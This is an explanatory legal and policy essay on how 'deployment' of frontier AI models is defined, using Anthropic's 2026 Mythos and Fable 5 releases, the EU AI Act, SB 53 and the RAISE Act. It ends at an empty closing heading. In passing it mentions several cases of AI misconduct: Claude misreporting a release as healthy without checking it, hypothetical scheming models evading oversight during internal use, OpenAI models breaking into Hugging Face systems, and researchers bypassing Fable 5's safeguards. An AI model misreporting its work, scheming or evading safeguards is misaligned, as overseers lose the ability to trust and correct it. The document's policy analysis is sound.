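# What counts as deploying an AI system when access and influence grow in stages

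## The steps from training to wide use, and the words for them

Deployment is the point or process by which an AI system starts acting in the world or being used by people. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models seldom release a new one to everyone at once. They use it internally first, then give access to a few chosen organisations, then to the public, and they keep changing it afterwards. Laws, company policies and researchers use the word "deployment" for different steps in that sequence. The definition can determine when a duty to test or report begins and who has to meet it.

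### From training to withdrawal

A model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically as the network processes huge quantities of text, images and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, divides training into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training turns the base model into something people would want to use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

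During training, the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of the model as it is at that moment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls them snapshots. Claude Mythos Preview also had parallel versions, including a "helpful only" one with no safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026), the type of document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. So even at this stage, "the model" is several related files. Only the developer's own technical staff can use any of them, and the model interacts only with its training data and the practice tasks they set it.

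Testing overlaps with training. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between the two until the model meets their specifications. Most testers work for the developer, but Anthropic also gave several outside groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview to look for dangers in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Outside testers sometimes get a version with fewer safeguards than any customer will see, but what the model does for them is not meant to affect anything outside the test.

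That changes with internal use, when the developer's employees give the model real work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that frontier companies keep their most advanced models at this stage for weeks or months before any public release. The users are still all employees, but the model can now reach the company's code, its servers and the research that goes into the next model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists as one shortcoming a case in which Claude reported a production release as healthy without checking it properly. A production release is software going live, so if Claude makes such a mistake, its effects may reach beyond the company.

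Next the developer may grant limited access to outsiders it chooses, such as named partners or approved customers, usually on terms governing how they may use the model. The model then works on the partners' systems as well as the developer's. Others sometimes influence who gets access. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

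General availability means that anyone who accepts the ordinary terms of service can use the model, either in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. At this stage, the developer has limited control over what the model affects. For example, a shop can build a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model, and the shop's customers then use that model without signing up for it or knowing its name.

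Updates come next. Developers retrain the model on new material, connect it to new databases, or change the filters around it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that such changes let capabilities build up without repeating the costly pre-training. The last step is withdrawal, when the developer shuts off access for some or all users. The developer can do this only while the model runs on machines that it or its cloud partners control. Some developers publish open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and nobody can take those copies back.

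The order is typical rather than fixed. Steps overlap, and a model can stop at any of them.

### Words with more than one meaning

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the interface, tools, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Many systems can use the same model and still differ greatly in what they will do for a user.

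The same authors use this distinction to separate deployment from release. They define deployment as making the integrated system available for its intended use, either internally, for the developer itself, or externally, for private customers or the public. Model release is making the base model accessible to others, either as downloadable weights or only through an API. By these definitions, either can happen without the other. For example, a company that provides a finished system only to its own staff has deployed it without releasing a model. A laboratory that posts model weights with no interface has released a model, but it may be months before anyone deploys it.

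Deploying a system and releasing a model overlap, because API access is both one of the usual ways to deploy a system externally and the closed form of model release. Most people use "release" more loosely, to mean giving outsiders access to a model or a system in any form, and the word has that meaning from here on.

"Deploy" can also mean either supplying a system or using it, and Anthropic's own pages from the spring of 2026 use it both ways. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes partner organisations "deploying the model" to scan their code for weaknesses, so the customer deploys. Ten days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", where the supplier deploys. That figure, given three days after launch, seems to count the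 people who could open the model rather than those who had. The company's April system card also describes "deploying" an early version for internal use, where the supplier and user are the same firm. In the EU's AI Act, "deployer" refers to the user of a system, who is usually the developer's customer.

Software engineers have long distinguished deploying code from exposing a feature to users, though the public tends to treat the two as one act. A team can deploy new code to its live servers with the new feature switched off, so the code is running but customers see no difference. Days later, the team turns the feature on for 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Engineers consider the code deployed before any customer sees the feature. This usage carries over poorly to AI models, because a model in internal use is already doing work, while a switched-off feature does nothing.

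### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's releases of 2026 went through nearly all of these steps in public view, and the company's own pages date most of them.

While Claude Mythos Preview was still in training, early signs suggested it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, for the first time, before giving its staff wide access to an early version. The review was meant to gain some assurance the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Staff got that version on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had not required that decision.

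The public learned of the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks after internal use began, which agrees with the "at least six weeks" that Maheshwari and colleagues give. That day, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) a programme of defensive security work with eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It said it had also given access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The company wrote that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks" before the announcement. It did not say when the first partner got access, but this was probably in March. Staff in February and partners in April may not have had the same checkpoint, since the February version was an early one.

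On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme, which had roughly 50 initial partners, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The commonly quoted figure of 200 is the sum of the two groups. Fewer than that were using the model on 2 June, because each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. The model was still closed to the public, but the initial partners had already used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

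Anthropic wrote in the same post that general release of such capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had developed them yet. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later, on 9 June.

Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, though some press accounts read as if Anthropic had made Mythos Preview public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described a company that had gone from judging "this model" too disruptive for all but a handful of organisations to releasing a public version of it in less than three months. Anthropic describes a new model in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have identical weights. Fable 5 has added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. When one of them triggers, an older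 and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and on 9 June it went only to a small number of trusted partners. In the terms set out above, Anthropic put one model into two systems and, on the same day, gave Fable 5 general availability and Mythos 5 limited access. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the behaviour of one group of Fable 5's safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the Commerce Department had used national-security export controls, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal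 use as well as release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

By Anthropic's account, the government issued the order because of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute because the government had stopped its product, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had repeated the exercise with less capable models and that many of them found the same vulnerabilities. The case matters here mainly because the dispute was about the safeguards, which are one part of the system, but the order cut off access to the whole model.

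The order did not cover Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that access to its other models would not change. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos confirmed they still had the preview. But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had been invited into the programme shortly before, learned that it would not get access. It was unclear how Anthropic was deciding which organisations got access. For a time, some partners could still use the older, more restricted model after the general public had lost access to the newer one.

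Access returned in stages. A set of US organisations regained Mythos 5 following government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products, with the big cloud platforms to follow. Press reports put the interruption at two weeks or about three, but by Anthropic's dates it lasted nineteen days. The system that returned had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

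Anthropic then loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. A further version has followed, with its own product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On 6 October the company moved the Glasswing partners into a new three-tier access scheme.

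Suppose an official has to enter a single date in a register for Anthropic's deployment of this model. Staff were using an early version on 24 February, and outside partners had the model some weeks before the announcement of 7 April. The public could use a successor from 9 June, lost access to it on 12 June and got an altered system on 1 July. The official would have to decide what the entry refers to before choosing a date.

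## Deployment as first supply to outsiders

In this section, "deployment" means a single event, the first supply of a model to anyone outside the company that developed it. The official with the register could therefore enter the date Anthropic first gave the model to an outsider. The EU and California have both written versions of this definition into law. The versions differ on where the supply must happen and what the outsider wants the model for, and both differences can affect whether a preview for chosen partners counts as deployment.

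### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's AI Act calls this event "placing on the market", a term from EU product law. Article 3(9) defines it as the "first making available" of a model on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available when, as part of its commercial activity, it supplies the model for distribution or use on that market, whether for payment or free of charge.

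A company can therefore make a model available many times, once for each new customer, but can place it on the market only once. The company may be based anywhere, as long as it supplies the EU market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions four ways to place a model on the market: software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) expanded the earlier list of examples to nine. The additions include a cloud service, a copy installed on a customer's own servers, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. The ninth example covers some internal use by the developer.

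None of the examples depends on how many people get access. A developer that copies a model onto one customer's servers has placed it on the market, just as it would have by opening a chatbot to everyone. This also applies to a model built into a product, so a company that launches a chatbot in the EU has placed both the chatbot and its underlying model on the market.

Indirect supply can count too. Suppose an American developer gives a model to an American software firm, and the firm builds it into a product that it sells in the EU. On the Commission's reading, the model reaches the EU market when the product does, and the developer is its "provider", the party that carries the duties. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, the software firm becomes the provider instead.

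All of this is the European Commission's interpretation, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative one. But the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It also calls for case-by-case assessment, which leaves it discretion in disputed cases.

### What the developer owes on that date

In the EU, the duties cover models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it generates text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train. By the time a provider places such a model on the market, the provider must have technical documentation for the authorities, separate documentation for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must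 also appoint a representative there beforehand.

The Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced models and could spread widely through the economy and society. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, signatories must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before placing a model on the EU market, and they may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

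Some EU duties, however, begin before first supply. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission expects developers to estimate the figure before the main pre-training run starts. Notice can therefore be due months before the model is finished. The duty to assess systemic risk also begins when that training run starts.

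This does not quite fit the Act's definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and a developer halfway through training has not done so. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission refers to notifying it about models "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that the developer's plans are enough. If so, even the early duties depend on first supply, though that supply need only be intended.

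*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. A developer "deploys" one by letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. This definition is simpler than the EU's because it doesn't mention a market, a territory or commercial activity. Unlike the EU's, it excludes access given to a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

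The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a model. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as well as a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The requirement also applies to substantially modified versions of a model.

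SB 53 requires the report to include a release date, but it defines "deploy" but not "release". If a developer supplies a model to ten partners in March and to the public in June, it has deployed the model in March and the report is due then. It is unclear whether that report should give the March date or a June date that may not be fixed yet. Release dates in different companies' reports could therefore refer to different events.

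New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, originally also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment. The amendment of March 2026 redrafted the Act along the lines of California's SB 53. It now defines deployment much as California's law does, as making a frontier model available to a third party, with an exception for development and evaluation. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

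Neither state prohibits a developer from deploying a dangerous model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, and to follow the process it describes. CMS puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and doubts that this would deter a large company. Under this kind of law, the date of first supply mainly determines when the public can read the developer's disclosures.

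### The case for using first supply

The practical argument for treating first supply as deployment is that outsiders can verify it. Supply leaves evidence in other people's hands, such as contracts, invoices, accounts and the model's answers, whereas nobody outside a company can tell how many of its employees used a model last week. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", SB 53 directs it to aim for definitions that outside parties can verify. The department should also prefer simple tests that a developer can apply before it starts training or deploying. The law does not set these criteria for the word "deploy", but first supply meets all of them fairly well.

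The developer also controls when first supply happens. It decides when to open the API or sign the first contract, so it can have the report ready that day and has no excuse if the report is missing. If a duty began when a model became influential, or when someone first got hurt, the date would depend on other people's actions, and the developer might learn of it only afterwards. Because legislators can name the event in advance, they can also attach duties to the weeks before it, as the code of practice does with its two-week rule.

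A deeper reason to care about the first outsider is that the people using the model are no longer the people who built it. The developer's employees can look up the test results or ask the team that did the training, but a hospital software firm that rents the model through an API cannot. Much of the Commission's reasoning for the documentation duties is that firms that build on a model need to understand what it can and cannot do, both to make a working product and to meet their own legal obligations. That need begins with the first customer, even a small one.

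Outsiders can check whether supply has occurred less easily when access is limited than when a launch is public. The Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic told the public, and a California or EU official had no obvious way to find out during that time. Anthropic also left most of the recipients unnamed. Supply is easy to verify once somebody discloses it, but the developer largely decides when to disclose a confidential preview.

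### Partner previews and California's exception

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners for their security work. Whether this counts as deployment under California's definition depends on whether the exception for developing or evaluating the frontier model applies.

The wording suggests that the exception does not apply, because the third party must be developing or evaluating the model itself. A bank that runs Mythos Preview over its payment software is using the model to evaluate that software. This looks like ordinary use of a product, though by a small and unusual group of customers.

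On the other side, Anthropic called the model a preview, and it must have learned a good deal from months of work by skilled security teams about what the model could do and what safeguards a wider release would need. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described Glasswing as a way for key organisations to test the model's capabilities before that release. The word "primary" in SB 53 allows for access that serves two purposes, but the statute has no test for which one is primary and does not settle whether the developer's purpose or the partner's counts.

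The more natural reading is that Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview to its partners. The exception fits recipients such as the UK's AI Security Institute much better. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview and published its findings in April, and its purpose was clearly to evaluate the model. So Anthropic could have deployed the model to a bank without deploying it to the institute, even though both had access in the same weeks. This result is sensible because a law that treated every outside test as deployment would discourage developers from inviting testers.

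The distinction affects whether a transparency report was due, and when. If Mythos Preview passed the 10²⁶ threshold and partner access was deployment, the report was due when the first partner got the model, probably in March, and the system card that Anthropic published in April was some weeks late. If the exception applied, Anthropic owed no report for the preview and published the card voluntarily. Anthropic could also take a middle position, that the early weeks were a trial and the real security work began later. An outsider would have trouble disproving that without seeing the partner agreements.

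A developer with a sensitive model therefore has some reason to describe early access as evaluation. SB 53 weakens that reason by letting developers redact a report to protect cybersecurity, public safety or trade secrets, provided they explain the redaction. A company that fears its report would help attackers can remove those details and still publish on time.

### Whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market

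In the EU, the argument was about territory. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April 2026 that all the partners Anthropic named were American. Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who had worked on drafting the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the market. If it had, she said, it would have faced binding obligations.

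The Commission seemed to agree about the facts, but it avoided deciding whether anyone had supplied the model in the EU. On 17 April it said that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available there, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the code of practice, which Anthropic had signed, requires a company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The code therefore gave the Commission grounds for talking to Anthropic without settling the question of supply.

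If no one in the EU could get the model, Anthropic had not made it available there and so had not placed it on the market. But it is hard to be sure that no one could. Supplying a single European company among the 40 or so unnamed organisations could have been enough to count as placing it on the market, since the Commission's examples include a copy on one customer's servers. Microsoft and JPMorganChase, two of the American partners, have staff and computers in Europe, so a contract signed in New York may let an engineer in Dublin use the model. The guidelines leave questions such as whether that is supply "on the Union market" to case-by-case assessment.

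The rule on indirect supply does not obviously apply. It covers a firm that builds a model into a product and sells the product in the EU. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws and then repaired their software, so European customers received repaired software that did not contain the model.

The AI Act also covers some cases in which people in the EU use the output of an AI system located elsewhere. CMS thought it unclear whether this would include a model that was blocked in Europe but used to attack European computers. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on this exemption if it needed to. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Glasswing was probably not testing of that kind. That last conclusion is doubtful, because the partners were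 running the model on software that people depend on every day. If this was a test at all, it is hard to see how it was not a test in real-world conditions.

Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy at Pour Demain, argued that the Act gives the Commission's AI Office a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to deploy it in the EU, because the Act covers a model's whole life, including pre-training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. This matches the Commission's approach to early notification. The argument's weakness is that Anthropic had announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and a regulator cannot easily prove that a company has a plan it publicly denies.

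### What the Commission has decided since

The Commission's public statements after April were mostly about getting access. On 4 May, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos and that they were assessing the implications under EU law, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). Two days later, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told the European Parliament that from 2 August the Commission would be able to demand information, obtain models for evaluation, impose fines and, in extreme cases, restrict a model's availability on the European market, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The Commission can also formally designate a model as a systemic risk, but The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most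 advanced cyber AI model* reported in May that it had not done so for Mythos.

In June Anthropic extended the preview to organisations in more countries and invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join them. This weakened the view that the model was outside the EU. If any of the new organisations was a company in the EU using the model for its own work, Anthropic had supplied the model on the Union market. ENISA's access would have been a harder case, because a public agency that tests a model looks more like an evaluator than a customer. The AI Act has no exception worded like California's, so a lawyer arguing that ENISA's access was not supply would have to rely on the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market.

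The US order of 12 June put off the question of ENISA's access for some time. On 1 July the Commission said that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 14 July, Sioli described a new EU plan on cybersecurity and AI as a blueprint for organising access to such models and choosing trusted users (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) added that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The Commission did not say in any of these statements whether Mythos Preview had ever been on the Union market.

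Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June. The EU's definition applies to the model, regardless of the safeguards around it. Assuming that Europeans could sign up for Fable 5, Anthropic therefore placed the model they share on the Union market that day. ENISA still waited until September, after months of negotiation, to try the version with the safeguards lifted. Market status brings documents and legal duties, but it did not get the agency a copy to test.

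The same reasoning might settle the case of Mythos Preview. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Anthropic presented Fable 5 as a new model, but if it came from the same run as Mythos Preview, the Commission would treat the two as one model, which Anthropic placed on the market no later than 9 June. If the runs were separate, Mythos Preview may never have been on the EU market.

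### Who controls the trigger

Because the developer controls first supply, the date is predictable, but the developer also chooses when its duties begin and, in the EU, whether they begin. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, concluded that keeping Europe out was a "rational choice". Placing such a model on the European market would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny, which it avoided by leaving Europe out of the programme.

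There is little evidence that this was Anthropic's motive. The company had already signed the code of practice, and The Decoder thought that Europe's exclusion had more to do with its lack of a testing body as capable as the UK's. Anthropic also released Fable 5 worldwide two months later, less than eight weeks before the Commission was due to gain the power to fine. A company determined to avoid EU duties would have been unlikely to do that. Still, the incentive exists whether or not Anthropic acted on it. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules already reach foreign developers, which is why CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, argued that Europe does not need a new law. But the rules apply when a developer places a model on the European market, and a foreign developer that confines a powerful model to partners elsewhere has not done so.

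This gap comes from the territorial part of the EU's definition, not from first supply as such. Under SB 53, giving the model to a third party in any country counts as deployment. A developer could avoid the transparency report only by keeping the model to itself or by showing that its partners had access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

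## Deployment as first real use, including inside the developer

In this section, "deployment" means the first time a model does real work for anyone, including its developer. By this definition, Mythos Preview was probably deployed on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got an early version. Some researchers also count internal use as deployment, but California's definition does not, however much work the model does.

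Internal use, which many writers call "internal deployment", means that a developer uses its own model for real work, beyond testing it. An engineer who gives a new model a broken program to see whether the model can fix it is testing the model, but if she has it repair a fault in the company's billing software and ships the repair, she is using it. Lawyers who have the model draft contracts and researchers who have it write code for training its successor are also using it.

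### Why a model can matter before any outsider has it

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue at length for governing this stage. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. They define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. This is slightly broader than first real use, because a system counts as deployed once staff can use it, even if nobody has yet. Availability and first use will usually be close together, because employees who get a better model have good reason to start using it.

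People who count internal use as deployment argue that the most capable systems exist first inside the companies that build them, where they may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers eventually get. AI research is an unusually valuable internal use. If a model speeds up the work on its successor, the leading company extends its lead, and it may then prefer to keep its best models away from customers and competitors. Some models might be used only inside one company, and a register based on first supply would list them as never deployed.

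Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. The first is that a company could unknowingly use a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. The system could then gain access to more resources while helping to build the next model. The second is that a company could accumulate enormous economic or political power before anyone outside noticed. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their systems internally.

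There is now some evidence for the speed-up. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason, though not necessarily all of it. Some of that help presumably came from models that customers could use too, but the speed-up is an effect of internal use and doesn't depend on customers having access.

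METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) agrees that testing before public release can prevent many harms, but objects to treating an unreleased model as completely safe. Employees could misuse the model, thieves could steal its stored weights, or the model could act against its developer's intentions. METR therefore wants developers to forecast capabilities before training, test earlier and tighten security throughout.

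The theft argument gives little support to defining deployment as first real use. A thief can copy the weights on the day training ends, before the model has done any work. Security duties would therefore have to start before internal use, and a legislature can impose them without calling anything deployment. The argument from misuse and misbehaviour supports this definition much better, because both become more likely when many employees connect the model to the company's code and servers.

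If internal use counts as deployment, delaying public release postpones only part of deployment. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding a model back from the public unless its developer also delays development and internal deployment. A company that waits three months before release while its researchers use the model every day delays little besides public access.

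### GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI

GPT-4 is the standard historical example. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites OpenAI's system card as showing that the model was available inside the company for six months before its public release in March 2023.

OpenAI spent much of that time testing the model and making it safer. But when it launched GPT-4, it also wrote that its staff had been using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the outputs of AI systems. This last use is an early case of a model assisting with AI development. OpenAI did not say on which day its staff began using the model for work, so the official could not get an exact date from the company's public account.

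OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for months before releasing it, so the gap between internal use and release can be long. This is weak evidence that such gaps are dangerous, since nobody has reported serious harm from that use. The argument for worrying about them depends on later models being able to do far more of a company's work.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act does not expressly say whether it covers internal use. Pistillo, who also works at Apollo Research, calls this an open question and examines four phrases in the Act's scope provision, Article 2, that might cover it.

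"Putting into service" is the best of the four. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. A company that builds a coding assistant and gives it to its engineers in Dublin fits this definition well. Pistillo infers that "supply" means making available, so the company would not need a customer.

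This reading is strong but has two limits. It covers a provider's own use of a system in the Union, while the largest American developers do most of their work in the United States. It also concerns systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk concern models. Recital 97 partly connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

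The ninth example in the Commission's guidelines covers internal use that falls outside that exception. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that, under this example, internal use alone can place a model on the market if it is essential to what the provider supplies to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would fairly clearly be covered. A developer that uses one to check every request from European customers before its public chatbot answers would probably be covered too.

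Using an unreleased model for research on the next model is harder to classify. A developer could say that the unreleased model only saves time and that its engineers could build the product without it. A regulator could answer that the company now depends on the model so heavily that it could not deliver the product on a similar schedule without it. The word "essential" supports the developer if the model helps only modestly and the regulator if it automates nearly all the work, but many cases in between are open to dispute.

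A second reading applies "placing on the market" directly to internal systems. This is strained because, under EU product law, this ordinarily involves a transaction between at least two parties, and a company's research team giving a system to its legal team does not fit that description well. The drafters also included "own use" in the definition of "putting into service", which they would have had little need to do if "placing on the market" already covered it.

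The third reading treats the developer as a "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses a system under their own authority in a professional activity. The definition does not require the user and the developer to be different companies, so the wording supports this reading for a developer established in the EU. But the reading has little effect, because most of a deployer's duties concern specific high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and a deployer does not have to assess the model's systemic risk.

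The last reading could apply to a developer in San Francisco. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the Union. This makes sense for an American system that ranks candidates for a job in Munich. Applying it to internal AI research would stretch the provision a long way, because one would have to argue that people in the Union who use a model are also using the output of an earlier model that wrote code for its training.

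Two exceptions limit what these readings bring under the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that the provisions are consistent: Article 2(8) exempts work before internal deployment, the Act applies once a system is deployed internally, and Article 2(6) exempts only systems made and used purely for scientific research.

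That is a sensible arrangement, and it places the boundary at first real use. The exemption depends largely on the word "sole". A general-purpose model that helps both the legal and research departments doesn't have a sole purpose, and neither does one that the company means to sell later. But a model built only for AI research and never sold would have the best claim to the exemption, though it is the kind that worries Stix and colleagues most. It is also arguable whether commercial work on a more profitable model counts as "scientific" research.

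A developer might reply that everything before first supply is "development" under Article 2(8). This argument works for research on the model itself, but less well once the model is a tool for other work. For example, when one model writes the training code for its successor, the developer is developing the successor and using the first model.

The argument became more urgent after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's technical report gave an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role. She argues that the AI Act may cover models a company never releases, so companies cannot assume that in-house models fall outside it. That cautious claim is right, given the Commission's ninth example, but it does not show that the Act generally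 covers a model used internally in California.

The EU's code of practice gives the Commission another way to oversee internal use. Signatories may go ahead with developing, using or supplying a model only if they find the risk acceptable, and they must report how they have used it, including in developing other models. Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with the question of the Act's scope, because they concern models that the Act already covers. If a developer plans to sell a model in Europe, the code covers the model's internal use before the sale, but the dispute over Article 2 remains for models that a developer plans never to sell.

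### Duties without the word "deploy" in California and New York

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of them. California's legislature later excluded that broader meaning from SB 53, under which deployment must involve a third party, and addressed internal use separately.

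Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

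A large developer therefore has duties before any outsider gets the model, even though under the law it has not deployed anything. These duties are lighter than those that come with supplying the model to outsiders. The transparency report is public, whereas the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The statute also does not define "extensively." Giving most of a company's engineers access to a model, as Anthropic did in February, surely qualifies, but twenty researchers running it day and night on the company's computers might or might not.

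New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, counted internal use as deployment. It defined deploying as using a frontier model or making one foreseeably available to third parties, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. This wording mattered more than it would have in California, because the original Act also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large developer could therefore have broken the law through internal use alone.

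The March 2026 amendment removed the prohibition and the reference to the developer's own use. It left internal use to the developer's risk framework, as California does. The original text was much closer to the view that a model is deployed once it does real work.

### What the developers' own policies require

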